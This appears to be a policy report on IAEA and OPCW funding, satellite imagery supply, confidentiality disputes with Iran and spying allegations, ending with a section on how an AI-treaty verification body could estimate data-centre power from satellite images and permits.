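Governments caused part of this growth by holding down the regular budget. The 3.8% increase they rejected for 2026 would have given verification about €6.5 million more. In *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, Carlson and Tilemann (2026) describe governments that insist on low budgets and then pay separately for the programmes they consider vital. They warn that this can give donors disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities. A donor can choose which project to fund, instead of being one voice among many on how the agency spends its regular budget.

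### Late payments

The regular budget isn't entirely secure either. The United States and China together owe 45% of it, and Carlson and Tilemann report that both have increasingly paid late. In June 2026 Grossi said the agency wouldn't be able to meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon.

The EU, commenting on the agency's accounts for 2025, put unpaid regular contributions at €124.2 million, or 28% of what members were due to pay for the year. Staff costs take up 74% of the agency's running budget, so even cancelling everything else would not cover a lasting shortfall of that size. Satellite images would be one of the easier things to cut, because the agency can order fewer of them without dismissing anyone.

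A member loses its vote only when it is more than two years behind on its payments, so a large contributor can withhold a lot of money before it faces any formal penalty. Carlson and Tilemann call the delays "bullying behaviour", but they give no example of either government demanding something in return. The secretariat has been preparing a proposal to enlarge its working capital fund, the reserve it uses while waiting for members to pay their bills. A larger reserve would help with late payments but not with a contributor that stopped paying altogether.

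### How a support task begins and ends

The IAEA's safeguards department gets voluntary help mainly through the Member State Support Programmes. According to the IAEA, 23 states and the European Commission contributed to 281 tasks in the year to June 2025. All five nuclear-weapon states have programmes. Thirteen of the 23 states are European, counting Russia. South Africa is the only African state, and the United Arab Emirates is the only one in the Middle East.

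It is unclear which states give the most to the IAEA's safeguards department. Carlson and Tilemann describe the United States as a long-standing major donor to the IAEA as a whole, and China as a significant newer one.

Suppose the imagery analysts want software to process thermal images. A staff member writes a proposal, and after the department approves it, a coordination team sends it to the support programmes. If a programme accepts, the IAEA and the programme each name someone to oversee the task. These two people agree on a plan. Both sides then write status reports and meet to review progress. At the end, the IAEA's officer reports what the task achieved and how the department is using the result, and everyone involved agrees to close the task.

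Because the proposal starts inside the department, a government can't hand over a tool and insist that the IAEA use it. But if no programme accepts the proposal, the analysts may never get their software. Donors can therefore influence the agency's methods without giving it instructions, by accepting some proposals and ignoring others. A public list of the proposals that nobody accepted would show how strong this influence is.

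The agency also has to tell donors what it lacks, so it publishes a list of the capabilities it needs to improve, and states with something to hide can read that list too.

### Cost-free experts and other help in kind

Support can be money, research, equipment, access to nuclear plants, or people. A cost-free expert is a specialist who works for the IAEA at a government's expense. Such an expert might build a program to sort documents or teach analysts to read radar images. Governments also pay for consultants and for junior professional officers, who are near the start of their careers. In 2024 the department began asking donors to fund up to 20 more junior posts, mainly to train future technical staff.

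This arrangement works best for a temporary project that needs a rare skill. It is riskier for permanent work, because the expert eventually leaves and the department has to find regular funding or another donor. An expert's nationality can also cause suspicion, as it did at UNSCOM, where governments paid most of the inspectors. The IAEA can reduce that suspicion by assigning these experts to general tools and leaving judgements about particular states to its regular staff.

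Some kinds of help would be hard to replace with money. The department ran 78 training courses in the year to June 2025 and held 34 of them outside Vienna, mainly at members' nuclear facilities. The IAEA has no enrichment plant or power reactor of its own, so it needs governments to let it train staff at theirs.

Equipment also creates costs long after its purchase. The about 55,600 items on the department's register cost it more than €259 million. It expects replacement costs from the late 2020s to exceed what past contributions have covered.

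### How far imagery and open-source work depends on donors

It is unclear how much of the imagery and open-source sections' spending comes from donors. The IAEA says its regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, while improvements in its capabilities depend heavily on voluntary support. Of the 26 plans that needed such support in 2022–2023, one was for satellite imagery and another was for information analysis.

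The January 2026 list of areas where the department still wants help includes the newer satellite sensors, processing documents in many languages on the network that isn't connected to the internet, finding changes in large data sets, combining images with maps and inspection results, and following the nuclear trade. Donors have already provided a good deal in these areas, including Sweden's plan for the imagery unit and the European Commission's trade software.

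If all donors stopped, analysts could probably still order ordinary images and read publications, since these are daily tasks. The damage would appear gradually, as their software aged and they fell behind in using new kinds of data.

### Where the images come from

The IAEA gets most of its images from companies. It uses radar satellites, satellites that often return to the same place, and services that stream images online. Its analysts can choose images from a supplier's catalogue. It is unclear whether any company gives the IAEA a discount, or how many images governments buy on its behalf.

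| Source | Main use | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial satellites | Detailed study of sites, down to about 0.3 metres per pixel | The company or the government that licenses it |
| Free public satellites, such as Landsat and Sentinel | Changes over large areas, at about 10 metres per pixel or coarser | The government or union that runs them |
| Governments' own satellites | Particular cases, such as Dair Alzour | The supplying government |
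| European Union Satellite Centre | Finished analysis for the OPCW and others | EU governments |

When the IAEA asked Iran about the vehicles at the Isfahan tunnels, it could cite commercially available images and didn't need a government's permission to raise the matter.

### The European Union Satellite Centre and the OPCW

The OPCW uses the services of the European Union Satellite Centre (SatCen), an EU agency near Madrid that analyses images for governments. SatCen's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 152 staff and another 20 experts on loan from member states. In 2025 SatCen acquired 6,383 commercial images, more than three times as many as the IAEA did in 2023, and issued 6,384 products.

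SatCen can give the OPCW trained imagery analysts without the cost of hiring them. But its main users are the EU's member states and diplomatic service, which set its priorities each year, and in a crisis the OPCW's requests compete with theirs. Member governments could also end the service, because SatCen works with international organisations under a mandate from the EU's Political and Security Committee, in which those governments sit.

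If the OPCW receives a finished report without the underlying images, it also depends on SatCen's interpretation. SatCen's analysts may be professional, but they work for governments that took a position on Syria long before the OPCW's investigators reached their conclusions. The OPCW can reduce the problem by asking for the images too and having someone from outside the EU examine them.

It is unclear how many reports the OPCW receives from SatCen, what they cost or who pays for them. It is also unclear how much the IIT receives in voluntary contributions, including through trust funds.

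The United Nations' satellite centre, UNOSAT, analyses images for UN bodies and governments. Some states would probably accept it more readily than an EU agency. But UNOSAT has no satellites of its own and uses images from commercial and public ones, so turning to it would change who interprets the images more than who supplies them.

### The missing images of Dair Alzour

In its Syria investigation, the IAEA had no sharp commercial photograph of the bombed building at Dair Alzour from an important period, the weeks before Syria cleared the site.

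It isn't clear why. In 2007 only a few commercial satellites could take sharp images, and they mostly photographed places where customers had ordered images. Few people outside the governments concerned knew exactly where to look, so perhaps nobody ordered a picture in time. A company might also have taken pictures and declined to sell them, or sold someone exclusive rights to them. The United States had bought exclusive rights to Ikonos images of Afghanistan in late 2001, which shows that such a purchase was possible, but not that anyone made one for images of Syria.

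The effect on the IAEA is much clearer than the cause. The agency had to rely on the pictures of the interior that two governments chose to supply, and it couldn't tell what they had left out. Selective supply is harder to detect than a refusal because the agency still receives images.

### The restrictions of 2026

In 2026 several suppliers limited access to images of places the IAEA badly needed to see. Planet, an American company whose many small satellites photograph most of the world's land every day, put a hold on images of Iran and the surrounding region. Vantor (formerly Maxar), an American company that sells much sharper images, also imposed restrictions. In July the European Union began delaying data from its Sentinel satellites by 24 hours.

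A delay of one day hardly matters to an analyst following construction over several months. It could matter more if lorries were leaving a tunnel, but Sentinel images are too coarse to show them clearly. An open-ended hold is more serious. Analysts can still work out what happened if the company keeps taking pictures and releases them later, but nobody can recover the record for weeks when it took none.

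It is unclear whether these restrictions affected the IAEA. A company may refuse images to the public but still supply an international organisation. The agency was still using images to track bomb damage in Iran in March 2026, so it had at least one source in the first weeks of the war, but this doesn't show whether a supplier later refused or delayed an order. The agency could clarify this by publishing how many orders were refused or delayed, without naming the places.

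Governments have a military reason to restrict images during a war, since pictures of damage or troop movements can help an enemy. But war is also when inspectors are most likely to have to leave, as they did in Iran. An inspectorate therefore risks losing its images while it has no inspectors on the ground.

### What a supplier can learn from an order

A company that receives an order for a new image learns the coordinates and the date. One order reveals little, but repeated orders for an unremarkable warehouse would show that the IAEA suspects something there. Online catalogues may reveal even more, because the supplier could record which images an analyst opened as well as which ones the agency bought.

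The company could pass this information on, or its government could demand it. A suspected state that received it could clear the site before inspectors asked to visit. The events at Dair Alzour and in 2026 don't show that this has happened to the IAEA, but such a leak would be hard to notice.

An agency can hide which site interests it by also ordering images of other places, but if it orders three extra images for each one it needs, it pays for four. Free satellite imagery works better, because the agency can download images of a whole country and search them on its own computers. It can also buy images of a large area around a suspected site, although this works only if the area contains enough other places that might interest an inspector.

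### When suppliers are parties to the dispute

A supplier can damage an agency's reputation without influencing its findings. The United States is one of the two largest contributors to the IAEA's budget, a major voluntary donor and the home of Planet and Vantor. It has also bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran can point to all of this when it rejects a finding, even if no American official has ever influenced an analyst.

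The IAEA has partly solved the same problem for environmental and nuclear samples. It uses 26 laboratories across the European Commission and 13 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, and regularly tests them against one another. If a state claims that an American laboratory is biased, the agency can point to results from laboratories elsewhere.

An agency could buy satellite images of an important site from companies in two rival countries and have analysts of different nationalities interpret them separately. This would help persuade the states that have to vote on the finding, though not a government determined to reject it.

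### Several suppliers and a larger archive

Buying from several countries would also reduce the risk from a supplier withdrawing. SatCen's experience shows that a large customer can change its suppliers. It got 8% of its data from European providers in 2011 and about 80% by 2025. It also has access to Spain's PAZ radar satellite under an early 2024 agreement, and is expanding cooperation with France, Germany, Italy and Luxembourg.

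SatCen made this change so that the EU would depend less on others, but it now relies mainly on one region. The IAEA would need suppliers from more regions. American companies and the EU both restricted their data in 2026, so a mix of American and European suppliers would not have been enough. Asian suppliers would help, although the agency would have to check their images for tampering, as it should with any supplier's.

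A second supplier need not cost much. The IAEA acquired 1,768 images in 2023. Buying duplicates of a quarter of them at $3,700 each, Andersson's estimate from 2000, would add about $1.6 million a year, or roughly 1% of the regular verification budget. Prices have changed since then, so this is only an indication of scale.

A good archive is useful too, because nobody can withdraw images that the agency already holds. Older images helped the agency follow the containers at Turquzabad, and it had commercial images of Dair Alzour from before the bombing. Acquiring one new image a month of each of 100 important sites would mean 1,200 images a year, about two thirds of what the agency acquired in 2023, so it would need more money or have to watch other places less. An archive also can't show what happens after a restriction begins, or at a site that nobody suspected earlier.

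### Assured access and pooled money

The IAEA could also ask suppliers for contracts that guarantee delivery during a crisis. These would help if a company wanted to give priority to a richer customer, but much less if a government ordered the company to stop. American companies need a licence to operate imaging satellites, and their government can restrict their operations on national security grounds.

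The agency would therefore also need the licensing governments to promise to exempt it from general restrictions, perhaps on condition that it kept the images confidential for a time. A government at war might still block access, for fear of leaks or because the images would show something embarrassing. But it would have to break a specific promise to the agency, which is politically harder than including the agency in a general ban.

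Pooling money addresses a different problem, the influence of individual donors. If governments paid into a common fund and the secretariat chose the projects, no donor could support only the work it liked. The fund could also cap each donor's share. Governments may give less on these terms, since many want to direct their money to particular work.

The IAEA has begun an initiative to make voluntary funding more predictable. It is asking governments to support areas such as training and laboratories for longer periods, and is considering a fund that could accept money, services and equipment from private companies. The fund would bring in new kinds of donors, but the agency should be especially careful about gifts from companies with an interest in its work, such as nuclear operators that it inspects and satellite firms that want its contracts.

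The regular budget is a better source of money for basic images than donors are. The images are cheap compared with the rest of verification, and every member would share the cost. The agency could then use donors' money for experiments with new sensors and software, where a delay would do less harm.

### An agency-owned satellite

An inspectorate with its own satellite could control what it photographed and keep its targets secret from suppliers. The idea dates back at least to the 1983 UN study, which put the running costs at $25 million a year.

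The sharpest commercial satellites have cost hundreds of millions of dollars each to build and launch, which is comparable to the IAEA's regular budget for a year. Smaller satellites are much cheaper but usually take less detailed pictures. The IAEA has €1.0 million a year of regular capital money for verification, so it could afford neither without a large gift, which would again make it dependent on donors. It would also need a country to launch the satellite and a licence or agreement to operate it.

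Even if the agency had its own satellite, it would still have to buy images from companies. One satellite could photograph any particular site only every few days, and an optical satellite could not photograph the ground through cloud. The satellite could also fail, and replacing it would take years.

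## How do inspectorates protect secrets and answer charges of spying?

Satellite companies may be able to work out which sites the IAEA suspects. The IAEA's own files on the states it inspects contain far more, including plant designs, inventories of nuclear material and the names of people who work with that material.

A state that opens a plant to inspectors takes several risks. A rival company could copy its process, and a stolen centrifuge design could help another country make a bomb. An air force could use the plant's layout to decide where to aim. Scientists whose names become known may be in danger. Israel killed a number of Iranian scientists in June 2025.

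In September 2005, 20 years before the attacks on its nuclear facilities, Iran asked the IAEA to protect its information, citing "the potential threat of armed attacks against nuclear facilities".

### The IAEA's rules

The IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), a letter of complaint from Iran's ambassador, quotes most of the rules that bind the agency.

| Rule | What it requires |
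|---|---|
| Statute, Article VII | Staff must not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn at work |
| Safeguards agreement, Article 5 | Only the Board and staff who need the information may receive it, and only as far as necessary |
| Safeguards agreement, Article 8 | The agency may ask only for the minimum it needs, and the state may keep its most sensitive designs on its own premises |
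| Additional protocol, Article 7 | The state may ask for "managed access", which limits what inspectors see |
| Additional protocol, Article 15 | The agency must have rules for handling secrets, terms of employment that protect them, and procedures for breaches |
| Staff Regulation 1.06 | The duty of silence continues after a person leaves |

Under managed access, an operator might cover part of a machine while inspectors walk past to check that nobody has altered the pipes.

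The IAEA's Board endorsed the agency's detailed confidentiality rules in March 1997, two months before it approved the Model Additional Protocol. Governments had drafted the protocol assuming they would get these rules in return for giving the agency more information. A state can ask the agency to classify a document as safeguards-confidential, and the agency may not declassify it without the state's consent.

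Inside the secretariat, staff see confidential files only if their work requires it, and they handle sensitive material on a network that is not connected to the internet. Departing staff must confirm that they have kept no confidential safeguards documents and promise never to pass on what they learned.

The Director General can dismiss an employee who breaks these rules, and can waive the person's immunity so that a national court can hear the case. The agency has much less power over former employees, because it depends on their home countries to act. In its letter, Iran demanded an investigation of Olli Heinonen, a former head of the safeguards department, but did not identify any secret he had revealed.

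Iran has a better argument about the information the IAEA shares officially. The Director General's reports go to governments through a website called GovAtom. According to Iran's 2021 letter, the site had more than 1,000 users from all the member states, including some who no longer worked at their countries' missions. Israel is a member of the IAEA, so its diplomats could presumably learn about Iran's plants there without spying. Iran complained that the reports gave amounts of material in grams and described the construction of its facilities, and that the media often had the reports before the Board met.

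Iran also says the agency needs its consent to publish these reports. Its safeguards agreement allows the Board to publish "summarized information" on nuclear material "if the States directly concerned agree". This wording gives Iran a reasonable case, but the Board regularly releases the reports anyway. It released the 3 September 2025 report after eight days. If the Board followed Iran's reading, any state under investigation could block publication of the findings against it. Iran's request to limit distribution to Board members is more modest, although 35 governments would still receive every report.

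### The OPCW's rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. The OPCW's secretariat sorts confidential information into three levels, and its staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A state can reject an inspector in advance, but it can't remove one from a team once the OPCW has announced an inspection.

The OPCW also has a Confidentiality Commission, nominated by member states, which can settle disputes over alleged breaches. Iran asked the IAEA to consider setting up a similar body. This was one of Iran's more useful proposals, because a state that suspects the IAEA secretariat of a leak currently has to complain to the secretariat itself.

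These rules do not prevent every leak. In 2019, internal OPCW documents about its investigation of an alleged chemical attack at Douma, in Syria, became public.

### The attempt on the OPCW's network in 2018

On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers in a hotel car park beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. According to the Dutch defence ministry, they worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. They were trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network with equipment in the boot of a hired car, including an antenna aimed at the building. The Netherlands expelled them the same day and made the case public that October.

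The OPCW was then working on two matters that concerned Russia. It had just confirmed the British identification of the nerve agent used against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, and it was about to investigate the alleged attack at Douma. The officers planned to go on to Switzerland, where a laboratory at Spiez tests samples for the OPCW. Russia said the men had been on a routine trip.

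The Dutch published the men's passports, photographs of their equipment, and a receipt for a taxi from a street beside a GRU building to a Moscow airport. Journalists then searched Russian records for the names and found that one had registered a car at a GRU address. Outsiders could therefore check part of the accusation themselves, and what they found supported it well.

A wireless attack of this kind threatens ordinary office computers most. It would not directly reach files on a network without a wireless connection, but stolen passwords and emails might help an intruder find another way in.

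### Iran's refusal of inspectors

A state with a safeguards agreement can refuse any inspector the IAEA proposes, or withdraw its acceptance later. It doesn't have to give a reason, so it can keep out someone it believes is a spy without proving it. The agency then has to propose someone else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

Iran has refused all American inspectors, according to the blog post *Iran Response to IAEA Board Report* (2025), whose author worked for the IAEA's safeguards department for many years. In September 2023 it also withdrew its acceptance of several experienced European inspectors, in response to actions by France, Germany and the United Kingdom at the IAEA Board. In June 2024 the Board called on Iran to reverse this decision (IAEA, 2025).

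Iran replied that the agency still had 125 inspectors for the country. Iran was right that this was enough people, since inspectors spent 1,260 working days there in 2024, or about ten for each of the 125. But the agency had complained about losing experience. An inspector who has visited a centrifuge plant for years is more likely than a newcomer to notice a change in the pipework.

The blog's author accepts that Iran had the right to refuse these inspectors and objects only to its political reason for doing so. The agreement doesn't forbid political reasons, so Iran probably broke no rule. But Iran was using a protection against spying to punish three governments, even though the inspectors were working for the IAEA.

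A later refusal followed an actual mistake by inspectors. On 14 May 2025 two inspectors at the Fordow enrichment plant kept some pages of its design information and took them to Vienna instead of leaving them in the agency's workplace at the plant. The agency returned the pages on 26 May and told Iran the next day that it regretted the oversight. In August Iran called this a breach of the safeguards agreement and withdrew its acceptance of both inspectors.

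The IAEA said that the pages described some of the interior but contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. It called Iran's decision unjustified because there had been no breach of confidentiality. There may have been no breach, but Iran could not check who saw the pages during those 12 days. The United States bombed Fordow less than four weeks after the agency returned them. There is no evidence that anyone used the pages to plan the attack, but it is easy to see why Iran no longer wanted the two inspectors.

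### Names allegedly passed to Israel

After the June 2025 attacks, Iranian politicians and media made much more serious accusations. The IAEA generally answers that it is independent and professionally neutral (Euronews, June 2025). It is unclear whether the agency has answered the specific charges in detail.

On 5 July 2025 Ebrahim Rasouli, an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament, told a Lebanese television channel that Grossi had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists. Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025) reports the claim but no evidence for it.

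Israel had other ways to learn the names. In 2007 the UN Security Council published a sanctions list that included Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of Iran's earlier weapons work, and Fereydoun Abbasi, another nuclear scientist. Fakhrizadeh was assassinated in 2020, and Israel killed Abbasi in June 2025. Israel also obtained Iran's nuclear archive in 2018 and had agents in Tehran.

This means the killings are not evidence that anyone at the IAEA passed on a name, though it does not prove that nobody did. The agency's open work can still draw attention to a scientist. The Security Council stated in its list that the IAEA had asked to interview Fakhrizadeh and that Iran had refused.

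### Devices allegedly hidden in shoes

A week after Rasouli's claim, Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that body searches found microchips in inspectors' shoes "every time" they entered a nuclear site. Iran International, a London-based channel that opposes Iran's government, quotes him from the Iranian news agency Fars in *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges* (2025). The newspaper *Kayhan*, then overseen by Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, repeated the claim later that month.

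Neither Nabavian nor *Kayhan* is reported to have produced a chip, a photograph or an inspector's name, so outsiders had nothing to examine. It is unclear whether any chip was found. If one was, it could have been a radio tag, which some manufacturers put in shoes to track stock.

Iran's official complaints make the story less believable. In the 41-point note of June 2025, Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA twice defended the refusal of inspectors without mentioning any device. Iran rejected the two Fordow inspectors that August, a month after Nabavian spoke, and the agency's account of Iran's letter mentions only the design pages. If guards had been finding chips at every visit, Iran would have had strong reason to say so in writing.

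Nabavian also suggested that the agency had helped reveal the enrichment plant at Natanz. But an Iranian opposition group revealed the plant in August 2002, and the IAEA first visited it in February 2003.

### Grossi's alleged Israeli contacts

The third charge is the only one for which Iranian media published documents. On 12 June 2025 Tasnim, a news agency affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, released images that it said proved Grossi had coordinated closely with Israel and "fully implemented its orders". The images came from a collection that Iran's intelligence ministry said it had obtained from Israel.

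Iran International's *Trump moots possible Israeli strike on Iran, regional conflagration* (2025) describes the images. One showed a letter to Grossi, dated 2016, in which Israel's ambassador to the IAEA, Meirav Zafary-Odiz, appeared to ask for a meeting. Others showed emails in Hebrew and messages between the ambassador and an Israeli academic about panel discussions.

Amir Rashidi, a digital security specialist at the Miaan Group, an Iranian human rights organisation, gave several reasons for doubt. The documents were screenshots, so nobody could check the data that records when and how a file was made. The page numbers were in Persian-Arabic script. The academic used a university email account, and Iranian hackers had broken into such accounts before.

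Grossi gave some support to the idea that Iran had obtained something. He said the collection seemed to concern Soreq, an Israeli research centre that the IAEA inspects, according to Ynetnews' *IAEA confirms Iran’s alleged data theft tied to Israeli nuclear research center*. But he was commenting on press reports, and a real theft would not show that every document was genuine.

Even if the letter is genuine, it doesn't support the charge. Grossi was Argentina's ambassador to the IAEA in 2016 and did not become Director General until December 2019. Ambassadors in Vienna often meet each other, and a request for a meeting does not show that he handed over Iranian data.

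Iranian officials have continued to make the accusation. In November 2026 Eslami called Grossi an "obedient agent" who gave Iran's enemies sensitive information, according to *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran's Adversaries* in Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah. The article names no document that Grossi passed on. If Eslami meant Grossi's reports to the Board, Iran's adversaries do receive information from him, but reporting to the Board is part of his job.

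### IAEA documents in Iran's hands

The IAEA has also accused Iran of spying. On 31 May 2025 it reported "conclusive evidence" that Iran had actively collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Grossi told reporters on 9 June that this had happened several years earlier and was "clearly incompatible with the spirit of cooperation", according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025).

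In its June note, Iran appears to be responding to this passage when it complains of "slanderous language" and demands that the agency withdraw it. Iran objects that the agency presented no proof.

Iran is right on that point, because the agency did not publish the documents or explain how Iran got them. Some evidence had appeared in 2022, when Israel's prime minister, Naftali Bennett, released papers from the archive taken in Tehran. He said they showed that Iran had stolen IAEA documents and used them to prepare its answers to inspectors. If the agency was relying on the same papers, its case started with material from Israel. But the agency could check this material better than most of its kind, by comparing the documents with its own originals.

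The accusation is better supported than the story about the shoes, but outsiders still have to take much of it on trust. If Iran had highly confidential documents, someone gave them away or the agency failed to protect them, and other states' secrets may have been at risk too.

### The suspension law and threats to staff

Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025, less than a day after the ceasefire with Israel. Parliament accused the agency of supplying intelligence that had helped the attackers. President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the law on 2 July.

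An anonymous analyst in Tehran, writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington research group, says the law bans installing new cameras, giving inspectors access and sending reports to the agency. The Supreme National Security Council, Iran's highest security body, decides when the conditions for cooperation have been met, including the physical security of nuclear sites and respect for what Iran sees as its right to enrich uranium. The analyst also says Iran expelled the inspectors, but the IAEA says it withdrew them for their safety.

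In practice the law has worked more like a permit system than a complete ban. According to Press TV's *Iran's foreign minister* (2025), the council let inspectors watch the refuelling of the Bushehr power plant in August 2025, but Araghchi said this did not mean full cooperation. That month Iran also proposed that the agency request each inspection of an undamaged site separately. Iran offered to report on the damaged sites within a month of an agreement, and then to negotiate what to do next.

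The IAEA answered that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but offered to adapt its methods to Iran's security concerns. In a note published by Mehr News in September 2026, Iran's mission argued that the agreement contains no provisions for wartime. This gap is a good reason to negotiate special arrangements, but it does not give Iran a right to suspend the agreement.

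The accusations also put people at risk. Iran International's *'IAEA is eye of Mossad and CIA,' Supreme Leader's daily says* (2025) reports that *Kayhan* called for Grossi's arrest and execution, and that a judicial official, Ali Mozaffari, said Iran might try him in absentia. It also reports that Britain, France and Germany condemned the threats. Inspectors entering a country where a leading newspaper calls the agency "the eyes" of its enemies have reason to worry about arrest, even with legal immunity.

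By November 2026 inspectors were still visiting only Bushehr. Foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei said on 15 November that cooperation would not change while the current situation continued, although Iran remained in the NPT for the time being (Report's *Iran expects no change in cooperation with IAEA* (2026)). An interview in the state-owned newspaper Iran Daily lists what might make inspections acceptable: an agreed list of inspectors, direct Iranian supervision, protection for military and industrial data, and legal guarantees that the agency would answer for any misuse. Existing agreements provide for some of this. Accountability for misuse would be the most valuable addition, and an independent commission could help provide it.

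### Publishing evidence and keeping secrets

If the IAEA publishes more of its evidence, outsiders can check its findings, but governments may share less with it. The balance depends on the type of evidence.

Commercial satellite images are the easiest to publish because anyone can buy them, but even these can cause trouble. On 10 September 2026 Grossi said that images showed new activity at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz that inspectors had not been able to visit. Trump had threatened that week to strike it. Shafaq News' *Tehran* (2026) reports that the next day Baghaei accused Grossi of linking technical reports to the justification of war. Grossi probably told the United States little new about the site, because Trump had already spoken of activity there and CSIS had published its own analysis. But a statement from the IAEA carries more authority than one from a government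 that wants to attack.

The agency can also publish laboratory results without revealing much about a plant's layout. Design information should stay secret, because an attacker could use it and few outsiders need it to judge a finding.

Documents from other governments are the hardest to make public, because publishing one may expose the person who supplied it. The agency could at least show the accused state an edited copy so it can respond.

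A general rule of secrecy would be a mistake because states need published findings that clear them, as Iran's own behaviour shows. In 2021 Iran asked the IAEA to leave detailed results out of its reports. But in June 2025 it publicly quoted the IAEA's finding that there were no credible signs of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme under way in Iran. It also cited the number and cost of inspections there to show how closely the IAEA was watching it.

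A small panel of outside experts could check the evidence that must stay secret. Its members would come from different regions, sign the same confidentiality undertakings as the staff, and report only whether the evidence supported the agency's conclusion. Any member could leak what they saw, so governments might refuse to show the panel their most sensitive intelligence.

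## What analytic staff would a body verifying AI agreements need?

No treaty yet limits how much computing power an AI developer may use or what capabilities its models may have. The staff an AI verification body needed would depend on what governments agreed to limit and how much of that analysts could see from outside.

An agreement might cap the size of data centres, which house the specialised chips that companies use to build and run AI systems, or control who owns those chips. It might also limit training runs, the weeks or months of computing that produce a new model, or forbid models with certain capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

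| Limit on | What outsiders can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment, generators, power lines | What the computers are doing and often who uses them |
| Chips | Factories, company sales figures, some trade records | Where many of the chips end up |
| Training runs | Little except the site and its power supply | The run's size, purpose and data |
| Model capabilities | The behaviour of released models | Models that a company keeps to itself |

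Outside analysts would be most useful for the first two. To check a limit on training or capabilities, the body would need access to the computers or the models themselves.

### Estimating a data centre's power

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, already studies data centres from outside. Its *Methodology* describes how researchers combine news reports, company statements, building permits and commercial satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and found freshly cleared land with large new buildings. They confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

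A data centre can look like a warehouse from above, so the researchers look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They also use the cooling equipment to estimate power, because the computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. They count the units and fans, measure the fans, and estimate each unit's cooling capacity with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. They then adjust the total for heat from other equipment to get the "IT power", the power available to the computers.

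At a Google building in Omaha, for example, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 megawatts calculated from the water flow listed in a permit.

Permits also help analysts estimate a site's peak power demand. Backup generators burn diesel, so American operators usually need an air quality permit that lists them. The generators' combined capacity often matches peak demand, but not always, and a permit may describe a plan that the company later changed.

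The specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's estimate. Where Epoch AI had other values for comparison, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of those values. That range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the model using the same values. Their finding that about 80% of estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power is a better guide.

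Suppose a treaty banned data centres above 100 megawatts and an analyst estimated one at 120. If that estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 86 to 168 megawatts, so the estimate would justify a visit but would not prove a violation.

Several sources can narrow the range. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts of total power, and the researchers settled on 147. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was far too much for a building of that size. They might not have noticed the mistake if the estimate had been 300 megawatts. The model also doesn't work on some Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of chips, because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

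By late November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. The largest, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1,037 megawatts. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Many of the missing sites are simply too small or obscure to have attracted attention.

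Analysts can also use images to detect exaggeration. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares a company's announcements about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. On 21 April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. An AI verification body would also need to detect when a company builds faster than it admits.

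### What power does not reveal

Analysts can infer fairly little about a data centre's computing capacity from its estimated power unless they know which chips are inside. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 170 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of measurement, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis, has 946 megawatts and the capacity of 1,112,000 H100s. Horinger has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing capacity, so a treaty that set its limits in megawatts would be much stricter for Huawei than for SpaceXAI.

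Power reveals even less about what the chips are doing. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather. Several companies may also share a building. Lawfare, an American publication on national security, reports that more than 90% of public data centres rent space to several tenants, though these hold only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity.

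A forbidden training run could also finish before an analyst next looked at the site. If a treaty limited training runs to 10²⁶ operations, a site with the capacity of 81,000 H100s, running at 40% of its theoretical maximum, would reach the limit in about 18 days, and the building would look the same throughout.

### The chance of finding a hidden data centre

Published estimates mostly give the size at which detection becomes reliable, not a probability of detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts that size at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A more cautious study by the Federation of American Scientists concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and warns that satellite images are poorly suited to finding even large data centres without a lead. The cautious view seems closer to practice, because Epoch AI's researchers usually start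 from an announcement, a news report or a permit, and a state hiding a data centre would publish none of these.

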